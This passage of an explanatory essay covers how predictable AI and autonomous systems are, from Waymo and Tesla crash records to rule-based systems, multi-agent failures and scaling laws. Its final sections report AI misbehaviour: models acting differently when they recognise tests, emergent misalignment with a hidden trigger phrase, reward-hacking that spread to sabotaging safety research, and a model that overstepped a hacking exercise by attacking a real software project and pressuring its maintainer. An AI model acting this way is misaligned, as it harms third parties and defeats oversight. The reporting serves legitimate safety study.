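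Understanding AI argues that both sides exaggerate their differences. Without its sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's design would look much like those of Tesla and the British start-up Wayve, and Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". The companies also have commercial reasons to emphasise the contrast. Investors have rewarded Wayve and Tesla for seeming to have a radically new approach, while stricter safety standards would favour Waymo because of its long record.

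Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems, but they didn't meet its safety standard at its scale. This evidence is relevant because Waymo has built both designs, but Axios gives no figures for the comparison. Both companies have moved towards fewer, larger learned components, as Sutton's bitter lesson would suggest, but they disagree about how much readable structure to keep.

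### Waymo's record

Waymo (2026) analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and estimated that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as reporting 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. By those figures, Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where comparable human drivers would have had about 1,025.

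Waymo produced that estimate itself, but an independent study also found a large difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The advantage varies by city. The gap between robotaxis and human drivers is widest in Phoenix, according to Archer's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (2026), while Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception.

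### Tesla's record

Tesla has two services with separate records. FSD (Supervised) requires a driver who watches the road and is ready to take over. Tesla's robotaxis carry passengers, and since January 2026 some have operated without a human supervisor in the car.

Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles for the supervised version of FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, according to Electrek. That makes FSD look eight times as safe. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that the average US car is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. A fairer baseline is Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla reports one major collision per 2.18 million miles for these cars, according to Teslarati. Against that baseline, FSD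 looks about 2.4 times as safe.

Even this figure may be too generous. Tesla relies on cars to transmit their own crash data, and Senator Markey's office warned in a letter that a crash severe enough to destroy the transmitter may never enter the statistics. The figure also measures the software and an attentive human together, since drivers can prevent some collisions the software would have caused.

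Crashes reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, have increased. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 in July that involved Tesla's driver-assistance systems, four of them fatal. People also used FSD far more than a year earlier, so the number alone doesn't show that it became less safe. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths.

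In July, Tesla claimed that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). That claim depends heavily on what counts as "notable". *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, found three driverless crashes a month in federal reports from May to July, nine in August and six in September, a total of 24 in nearly 2 million miles. On 3 September, Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Cybercabs had been in eight crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

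These counts can't be compared directly with Waymo's 185 injury crashes, because most of the robotaxi crashes injured nobody. At Waymo's rate, 2 million miles would produce one or two injury crashes. Tesla's driverless record is still too short to show whether its cars are safer or less safe than Waymo's.

### What US regulators are investigating

NHTSA has several open inquiries into Tesla's software. One, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or entered lanes of oncoming traffic with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Some cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove through it. According to EVMagz, the number of reports had risen to 80 by December 2025.

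Another inquiry concerns glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. FSD has a system that should detect this and warn the driver. In the crashes reviewed in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either didn't detect the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in only three of them. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the regulator expanded the inquiry to 3.2 million cars and moved it to the stage required before a recall. Electrek noted that a third inquiry was examining how Tesla reports crashes.

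NHTSA has since opened an audit of how Tesla certified the Cybercab. In October, it began reviewing a petition over alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition includes three videos, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant it.

### Why the records don't settle which design is safer

A controlled comparison of the two designs would run both kinds of software in the same cars, with the same sensors, on the same roads. Waymo and Tesla differ in all three. Waymo's cars use cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's rely on cameras. Tesla's crashes in glare and dust may therefore be due more to the cameras than to the network, because a modular system with the same cameras would also receive poor images. Waymo found that visibility was far better when its cameras, lidar and radar worked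 together.

The cars also drive in different places. Waymo's operate in cities it has prepared for, whereas Tesla owners can use FSD on most roads and decide when to switch it on. If owners take over whenever the traffic looks difficult, the software's record will look better than it would if the software had to do all the driving.

Remote operators also complicate the robotaxi figures. Motorhead identified five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving, usually because the car had stopped or couldn't continue. These count as robotaxi crashes, although the network wasn't steering. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox.

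A company can know its failure rate quite well and still not foresee particular failures. Waymo can estimate its rate of injury crashes from more than 270 million miles of driving, but it says it can't find every rare case on the road, which is one reason it simulates them. It also says that driving with no human in charge still reveals situations that simulations can miss. Readable outputs are useful after a crash, when the object list should help engineers find out whether the car failed to detect what it hit or detected it and planned a bad path anyway.

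A failure can also become predictable once it has happened a few times. Several of the Teslas that ran red lights did so at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After the first few, a local driver could have expected the next one without knowing anything about how the network worked. Tesla has since taken action there. The fault in the visibility warnings is a bigger problem for predictability. If a car struggles in glare but reliably warns its driver, the driver can plan for the failure, as with the hypothetical car that does badly in fog. Without the warning, the driver may learn of the problem only when it is too late to brake.

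## Whether knowing the parts lets anyone predict the whole

When a modular car crashes, engineers can use the records passed between its modules to help find the one at fault. Computer scientists proved long ago that reading and testing every part beforehand won't always let people predict what the whole system will do, though supporters of inspectable designs often hope it might. Engineers also have decades of experience with large systems of readable rules against which to judge that hope.

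### What the halting problem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written such a program, called H. A programmer could then use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and does the following:

1. D uses H to find out whether the program would stop if it received its own text as input.
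2. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it runs forever if H outputs that D will stop, and stops if H outputs that D will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every question about a program's input-output behaviour that has different answers for different programs. Suppose a bank wants a checker that can tell, for any loan program, whether it ever approves an applicant with a debt ratio above 40%. For any program P, someone could write a loan program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, approves everyone. This loan program approves someone above 40% exactly when P finishes. A checker that was right about every loan program would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist, even if people can read every line of the code.

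These theorems only rule out a method that gives the right answer for every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, and a checker can avoid mistakes if it is allowed to return "don't know". Programmers can also write programs in a restricted form that makes proofs easier. For example, the bank's four rules contain no loops, so every application takes at most three tests, and the proof about the 40% limit was easy. The theorems don't apply to the bank's small network either, because it always does the same few calculations and then stops.

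So the theorems don't show that rule-based systems are easier to predict than networks. If rules can keep adding facts that trigger further rules, a rule-based system can compute anything an ordinary program can. Rice's theorem then applies to it, as it does to a coding agent that writes and runs its own programs.

A real computer has a finite memory, so someone could in principle list all its possible states. But even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ states, which is too many to list in practice.

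### A readable program with unforeseeable moves

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was largely hand-designed. It searched possible continuations and scored the resulting positions with a function that recognised thousands of patterns. Its engineers could see how all of this worked. But Deep Blue examined at least 100 million positions a second, or 18 billion in a three-minute move. A person checking one per second without a break would need about 570 years to get through that many. As Bostrom and Yudkowsky pointed out, the programmers had to give up predicting its particular moves to make it play better than they could.

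Deep Blue's designers could still predict rates, such as how often it would win. Test games gave them good reason to expect strong play, but not to be sure it would beat Kasparov. They could also have proved some limits on its behavior by examining a small part of the program. For example, if the code that lists the legal moves is correct, Deep Blue never plays an illegal one, whatever its search does. In these respects it was like a large neural network with a hand-written filter on its output.

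Reading Deep Blue's code didn't prevent every surprise, either. According to Murray Campbell, one of its designers, a bug made it play a random move in the first game of the match.

### How interactions and errors add up

Whether a system of 100,000 rules would still be transparent, as Muehlhauser asks, depends partly on how the rules interact. A system with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other, which is 499,500 pairs for 1,000 rules and about 5 billion for 100,000. At ten seconds per pair, one person could check the smaller system in about eight months, but the larger one would take nearly 7,000 working years. Some faults occur only when three rules coincide, and 1,000 rules have about 166 million trios.

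However, most pairs in a well-designed system can't interact. If each of the 100,000 rules can affect only ten others, there are 500,000 pairs to check, which again takes about eight months. The checking time therefore depends much more on the number of connections than on the number of parts.

Errors also accumulate. Suppose a system passes its work through twenty components, each right 99% of the time, and the result is correct only if all twenty are right. If their errors are independent, the result is correct about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

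Errors often have shared causes, such as a blurred document that confuses every component that reads it. This makes the chain more reliable than 82%, because the errors fall on fewer cases. Shared causes also make checking less reliable. Three checkers that each miss 1% of faults would all miss the same fault only once in a million if their errors were independent, but shared causes make this far more common.

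| How the errors coincide | The chain of twenty is right | All three checkers miss a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 82% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Half of each part's errors come from one cause that affects all of them | 90% | About 1 in 200 |
| All parts fail on the same cases | 99% | 1 in 100 |

An engineer who knows nothing about shared causes of error can say only that the chain is correct between 80% and 99% of the time. Even that range depends on each component staying 99% reliable on the inputs it gets from the others, which may differ from its test inputs.

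Checking agents' work along the way can greatly reduce failures. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses a team of agents whose central hub catches a fixed share of their errors. If a hub caught three quarters of the errors in the chain of twenty, the failure rate would fall from 18% to about 5%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the hub is equally likely to catch each one, which is doubtful if the hub runs on the same model as the agents it checks. Kim and colleagues measured a similar difference in real teams, where errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked separately with nobody checking and 4.4-fold when a lead agent checked their work.

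### XCON and the cost of changing a rule

John McDermott and his associates at Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON, the best-known example of a large set of readable rules. Customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) could choose the components of their computers, and some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that didn't work together. XCON corrected these errors and worked out where each component went in the cabinet.

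Polit, a DEC engineer, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that XCON had about 750 rules when it arrived in 1980 and 2,500 a few years later. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is about twelve rules every working day. XCON still performed well but was becoming harder to change. The number of rules had grown eightfold, but the number of possible pairs of rules had grown 68-fold, from about 281,000 to 19 million.

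In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) call maintaining large rule-based systems "a nightmare". They explain that usually nobody has specified what each rule is for, and that when several rules apply at once, the software chooses between them by criteria that don't appear in the rules.

Suppose the bank's software applies the matching rule with the most conditions, regardless of the order of its four rules. A loan officer adds a rule that approves anyone with a debt ratio above 40% and large savings, meaning it as an exception to rule 2, which refuses people with high debts. But the new rule has two conditions and rule 1 has only one, so the bank now also approves people with large savings, high debts and five late payments. Nobody could predict this from the rules alone, even though each rule is clear.

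Compton, Ramadan and colleagues write in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* that new rules were very easy to add to rule-based systems but "invariably affected the prior performance". Even MYCIN had hidden dependencies of this kind. Its designers listed the conditions within each rule in order of importance, because the program tested them and asked its questions in that order. Nothing in the rules explained this, so an editor who rearranged the conditions for neatness could have changed the consultation.

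DEC had a good idea of how often XCON was right, even while the staff struggled with the effects of changing a rule. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university lecture page.

### Rules that apply in only one place

Compton and colleagues describe a remedy called ripple-down rules. When the system makes a mistake, an expert adds a correction that applies only where the same sequence of rules has led to the same wrong conclusion. In the bank example, the exception for large savings would be attached to rule 2, so the software would check it only for applicants who met rule 2's conditions for refusal, and it could not affect anyone rule 1 had already refused for late payments.

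The system also stores the case that prompted each rule. If a new correction would change the result of a stored case, the expert has to make the correction more specific.

A hospital system called PEIRS used this method to interpret pathology results. An expert with no programming support added about 2,400 rules at roughly three minutes each, or about 120 hours, and the system was in routine use for four years. Adding a rule took almost the same time however many rules there already were. However, experts may have to enter the same knowledge in several places, though Compton and colleagues found less of this repetition than one might expect.

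PEIRS is good evidence that a rule-based system can grow without becoming unmanageable if its structure limits what each new rule can affect. But its task was classification, which suits this structure. XCON, by contrast, had to assemble many components that depended on each other.

### Changing anything changes everything

In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described a similar problem in learned systems, which they called "changing anything changes everything". In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) attribute it to entanglement. Training adjusts all the internal steps of a network together, so changing how the network represents one thing alters the input to every later step.

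Separate modules can also become entangled. Suppose a car's perception module reports every pedestrian as two metres closer than they are. The planning module, trained on these reports, learns to stop two metres past the point that looks safe according to the reported distances. An engineer then corrects the perception module, and its test scores improve, but the car now stops two metres too close to pedestrians. The engineer understood the fault and fixed it correctly, but the planning module had learned to compensate for it.

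### How teams of language models fail

Teams of language-model agents are a good test of whether knowing the parts is enough to predict the whole, because researchers can measure how well a model works alone and then read every message it sends to the other agents.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of runs from seven popular frameworks for building teams of LLM agents and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. About 44% of the failures came from the system's design, such as agents that repeated finished steps or failed to detect when to stop. Another 32% came from misalignment between agents, such as one not asking for information it needed. The remaining 24% came from poor checking of the result. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Newer models would do better, but redesigning a team also improved its results with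 the same model, so the model's ability can't explain all the failures.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,300 tasks in which teams of open-weight models debated an answer. The teams got 3,543 of them wrong. The researchers classified the errors in the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round, then compared failed debates with 500 successful ones. The table gives the share of debates that contained each kind of error.

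| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching a consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovering from a mistake | 37% | 94% |

Individual reasoning mistakes were equally common in both groups. The teams that failed were the ones that agreed too early or didn't correct themselves. The last row is partly true by definition, since a team that makes a mistake and ends with the wrong answer has failed to recover. The first two rows are more informative, because they suggest that an engineer who knew only how often the agents made reasoning mistakes couldn't tell which debates would fail.

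Increasing a team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Teams of identical models communicated better than mixed teams but recovered from mistakes less often, perhaps because they had the same blind spots, which would weaken their checks on one another. Giving the agents a way to look up evidence helped much more, cutting failures on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

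In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of having to work together. They gave eleven models 32 kinds of puzzle that a single copy could usually solve, then split the information between two copies that had to talk to each other. The weakest models' success rate fell by about half, and the best models' fell somewhat too. In failed conversations, the copies often invented facts, didn't ask for information they lacked, never combined what they knew, or accepted an answer without recalculating it. Telling the copies to avoid all four habits recovered about 38% of the loss.

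A statistical model based on features of the conversations, such as their length, explained nearly half of the variation in this loss on puzzles that weren't used to fit it. For an AI model that wasn't in its data, it could predict which tasks would have the largest losses but not how large those losses would be. Anyone adding a new model to a team would therefore still have to test the team.

How a team of agents is organised may also help predict how it will fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that forecast prediction market outcomes. In one case, agents that criticised each other abandoned a minority view. In another, agents working in sequence passed on weak evidence until the last one gave a confident forecast. The paper concludes that predicting such failures from a team's specification "appears feasible", though its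 experiment was small.

The ordinary software around the agents fails too. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that 22.0% of reported issues concerned the order and execution of the agents' work, and 14.7% concerned memory and stored state. People can read all of this code, but they still have to work out how it behaves when agents produce messages its programmers didn't expect.

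### Where proofs about parts do add up

The strongest evidence for modularity comes from software in which each part has a proven specification. CompCert, a compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, translates C programs into machine code in more than a dozen steps. Each proven step has a mathematical proof that it preserves the program's behaviour. If every step does so, the whole sequence does too, and adding another proven step doesn't weaken the guarantee. In the chain of twenty components, by contrast, because 99% is an average, not a guarantee, each extra component lowered the reliability.

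Testing supports CompCert's proof. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported feeding huge numbers of random programs to C compilers. They found errors in every compiler they tested, but CompCert's were all in parts without a proof. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong translation by the proven parts.

The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, applies the same approach to interactions. An Australian team proved in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C meet their specification, and later proved that it keeps programs apart unless the designer connects them. Twenty programs form 190 pairs. If the designer connects only 25 of those pairs, engineers can rule out direct interference between the other 165 without reading any of the programs, even if one contains an opaque neural network.

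The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and it assumes that the hardware behaves as the model describes. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a family of attacks in which one program can infer another's secrets from tiny differences in a processor's timing. The seL4 proofs did not cover timing, so they could not rule out such attacks. The proofs in guaranteed safe AI likewise depend on how well the world model describes reality.

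Parts that are proven to meet their specifications can also fail together if the specifications leave something out. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that interactions between controllers can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. For example, if a heater switches on below 20 degrees and an air conditioner switches on above 18, then at 19 degrees they run against each other indefinitely. Each device is proven to follow its rule, but neither specification covers the other device.

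### Symbolic seams between learned parts

Nobody has a full specification for a language model, so the methods behind CompCert don't transfer directly. Schuler and colleagues propose instead specifying the boundaries between learned parts, which they call "symbolic seams". A seam accepts only records in a declared format, checks them against a numbered version of the rules and logs the result.

Suppose the bank uses a language model to read applicants' letters and a separate program to decide on the loans. The interface between them might require each record to include a debt ratio, a whole number of late payments, an account age and a confidence level. It could reject a negative account age or send any record with less than 90% confidence to a loan officer. For learned parts, the interface can also set statistical requirements, for example that records marked 90% confident are right about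 90% of the time.

If the bank changes its lending policy, it installs a new version of the rules at the interface and can restore the old one if something goes wrong. If it replaces the language model, engineers test the new one against the same requirements. Schuler and colleagues argue that, as with a car's modules, the engineers would then need to recheck only that part and its interfaces. A limit on distance errors at an interface would also have revealed that the perception module was placing pedestrians two metres too close, before the planner learned to compensate.

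This would make changes easier to manage, but a new model could meet the requirements and still behave differently from the old one. Suppose both models misread 1% of letters. The old model's mistakes are scattered, while the new one's all concern handwritten letters from elderly applicants. Both pass the test, but the bank now treats one group much worse. Engineers could add a requirement for that group, but only if they anticipated the problem.

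Schuler and colleagues list the hard parts as open problems, including how to write checkable requirements for random outputs and how to estimate the effects of a change without exhaustive testing. They have not yet measured how well their design works. They also accept that end-to-end training can perform better because it exploits connections between parts that dividing the system into modules would remove.

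### When knowledge of the parts carries over

Knowing the parts helps predict the whole most reliably when people want to prove a limit on what the whole can do. The proof requires that each part it relies on meet its specification for every input it could receive, that the parts affect each other only through known connections, and that the limit follow from the specifications. Claude Code's sandbox can meet these conditions for a limit such as "no network access". But no specification of the parts implies that the agent will repair a program well, so users have to find that out by trying it.

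Knowing how often each part fails helps engineers predict how often the whole system will fail, but it is seldom enough. The parts also need to receive inputs like those in their tests, and engineers need to know how often the parts' errors coincide, which they can learn only by running the parts together. A team of agents that stays the same may then become fairly predictable. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) assumes that failures within a fixed team are often limited and recurring, so operators can learn from records of past failures. Replacing a model or adding a rule can make those records out of date.

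Predicting a single action is hardest, because someone has to follow the whole computation for that case. People can do this for the bank's four rules or its two-neuron network, but not for Deep Blue. Building an AGI from readable modules wouldn't help much if each decision took billions of steps.

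## How far an opaque system can be predicted by testing it

Predicting a large network's behaviour mostly requires running it and measuring the results, but some averages are regular enough for developers to forecast before training.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A loss of 1.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%.

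*Scaling laws* are formulas that relate the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used one, which in simpler letters is:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that remains however large *N* and *D* become, because text is never perfectly predictable. Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B* and the two exponents from small training runs, then use them to predict the loss of a larger one.

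If developers always divide their computation between *N* and *D* in the best way, they can predict the loss from total computation alone. The part of the loss above the floor then shrinks by the same proportion each time computation grows by the same factor. Suppose three pilot runs, each with 100 times the computation of the one before, reach losses of 2.5, 2.1 and 1.9. The improvement halved from 0.4 to 0.2, so by the law it should halve again with each further 100-fold increase. A fourth run should reach 1.8, and later runs should approach a floor of 1.7.

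Small errors grow as the forecast extends further ahead. If the third run had come out at 1.91, the forecast would be 1.82 for the fourth run and 1.78 instead of 1.75 for the fifth. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows errors growing in the same way in a statistical simulation, and adds that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve itself.

In practice, the forecasts can be very accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used 221 training runs of models with up to 4 billion weights to predict the losses of 23 larger models. The average error was 1.34% with one formula and 0.79% with another. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) came within 1% for five models that used up to 113 times as much computation as the largest run used to make the forecast.

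But forecasters have to choose the right formula and do the pilot runs well. On one family of language models, a formula without the floor mispredicted the larger models' loss on a word-prediction test by 22% on average, and adding the floor cut the error to 6%. Lourie and Cho's team found that tuning matters even more. They could not estimate a law reliably when they tried 16 combinations of training settings for each small model, but they got an accurate one with 256. Developers made an expensive mistake by following an influential law from 2020, which called for increasing the number of weights much faster than the amount of data. They trained several large models on too little text before a 2022 study corrected the law.

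### From loss to test scores

People who want to use a model care less about its loss than about whether it can do a particular job, which is harder to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that scores on particular tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Some scores level off as models grow, and a few get worse. Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so it can fall smoothly even when performance on one kind of problem doesn't improve smoothly.

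*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) kept the ratio of training tokens to weights fixed and found that a simple formula described accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks across 130 experiments. This suggests that some of the irregularity in benchmark accuracy comes from comparing models trained in different ways.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to make the forecasts instead of using a formula. The network uses the first 20% of a model's training run to predict the model's accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run. Its forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the model's true future loss. The network also estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts, and the ranges meant to contain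 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

Hu and colleagues tested only fairly small open models, with at most 12 billion weights. Their forecaster is also an opaque network, but that is acceptable for this purpose because people can check its forecasts against the results.

### Predicting success on a single task

An average score is a poor guide to how a system will do on its next task. In the self-driving example at the start, a passenger could predict a bad trip if they knew that the car drove poorly in fog. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) looked for the conditions under which language models perform poorly.

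Researchers wrote scales for 18 demands that a task can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. They then used a language model to score 16,108 test questions on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. On each scale, the ability of the model being tested is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a task demands level 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, even if its abilities exceed all the task's other demands.

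Zhou and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on the demand scores to forecast whether a model would answer a question correctly. Given one question that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, a useful forecast should give the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. Across 15 models, the forecasts did it 84% of the time on familiar kinds of question, 81% on new kinds of task and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. The forecasts were also well calibrated, so when they gave questions a 70% chance of success, the model answered roughly 70% of them correctly.

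Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of this work, gives an accuracy of about 88% for predictions about GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The original figures, 88% and 87%, came from comparing pairs of questions in this way, so they probably don't mean that 88% of individual predictions were right.

The method worked less well for models that write out long reasoning. On new benchmarks, the figure for OpenAI's o1 fell from 85% to 71%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 88% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Leading models have improved a lot since then, so forecasters need a steady supply of harder questions.

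### What a clean record proves

These methods predict whether a model can do what someone asks. People also want to know whether it will do something harmful that nobody asked for, and such behavior may be very rare.

Suppose a bank's chatbot must never reveal one customer's details to another, and it passes *n* independent tests of this. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

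After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is therefore 1 in 1,000. If customers then have a million conversations with the chatbot, the test results are still consistent with up to 1,000 leaks. The true number may be zero, but the bank would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million. It would also have to start again whenever it installed a new model. Waymo can estimate its rate of injury crashes only because its cars have driven so many miles.

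The bound is too optimistic if the tests aren't independent. The bank's 3,000 tests might be 100 rewordings of each of 30 situations. If the chatbot treats all the rewordings of a situation alike, the bank has effectively run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.

Conditions can also change after testing. Suppose the bank tests only short conversations, but 1% of real ones last for hours and the chatbot leaks something in 5% of those. There would be 500 leaks in a million conversations, and no number of short tests would reveal them. Testing the bank's loan network only on past customers could miss failures in the same way.

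A model that recognises tests causes a worse problem, because it may behave differently in them. Suppose it recognises 90% of the 3,000 tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 300 give information about real use, so the bound rises to 1 in 100, or 10,000 leaks in a million conversations. The bank may not know which 300 they are. Test recognition has already affected real results. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's misaligned behaviour appeared only when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests.

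### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can change a model in ways that its developers don't think to test. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an example that they called *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, including some that favoured AI enslaving humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

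They also trained a model on the same kind of flawed code, but with examples in which the user had asked for it to teach a security class. That model answered the other questions normally. So the flaws weren't enough to cause the effect, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant in the original examples was deceiving the user. Another version wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, and its other answers were misaligned only then. Someone who didn't know the phrase could have run thousands of tests without seeing any misalignment.

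Before publishing, Betley's team gave other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. The team hadn't predicted them either, and had found the effect by accident.

Later work partly explains this. OpenAI researchers found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that is also strong when the model reads the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it reduced them. Training on insecure code had apparently made the model behave more like such a character in general. Further training on a few hundred examples of good code largely reversed the change. Other groups produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

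In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more realistic case. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became more likely to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider effect mostly disappeared. This fits the explanation, since cheating with permission isn't a sign of bad character.

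Researchers are therefore much less likely to be surprised by another case of this kind. But they still can't calculate from the training data how often a model will misbehave, so they have to train it and test it on subjects far from that data.

### When a model's answers don't predict its actions

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave Claude Mythos 5 hacking exercises on a simulated network, with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this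 caused no real-world harm.

A natural way to predict such conduct is to ask the model whether it would be acceptable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how well that works. They replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, with each edit adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

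After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. It still attacked in every observed run after 16 edits. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked when they answered that an attack would harm real people, although for some of them the gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question.

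Mythos 5 would therefore have scored well on a test made up of such questions, and a forecast based on that score would have been badly wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they don't have enough detail about the training to confirm this.

They also ran 100 simulated security exercises in which a model could attack an outsider. When the model didn't go through with an attack, the last column of the table shows the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

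| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
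| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

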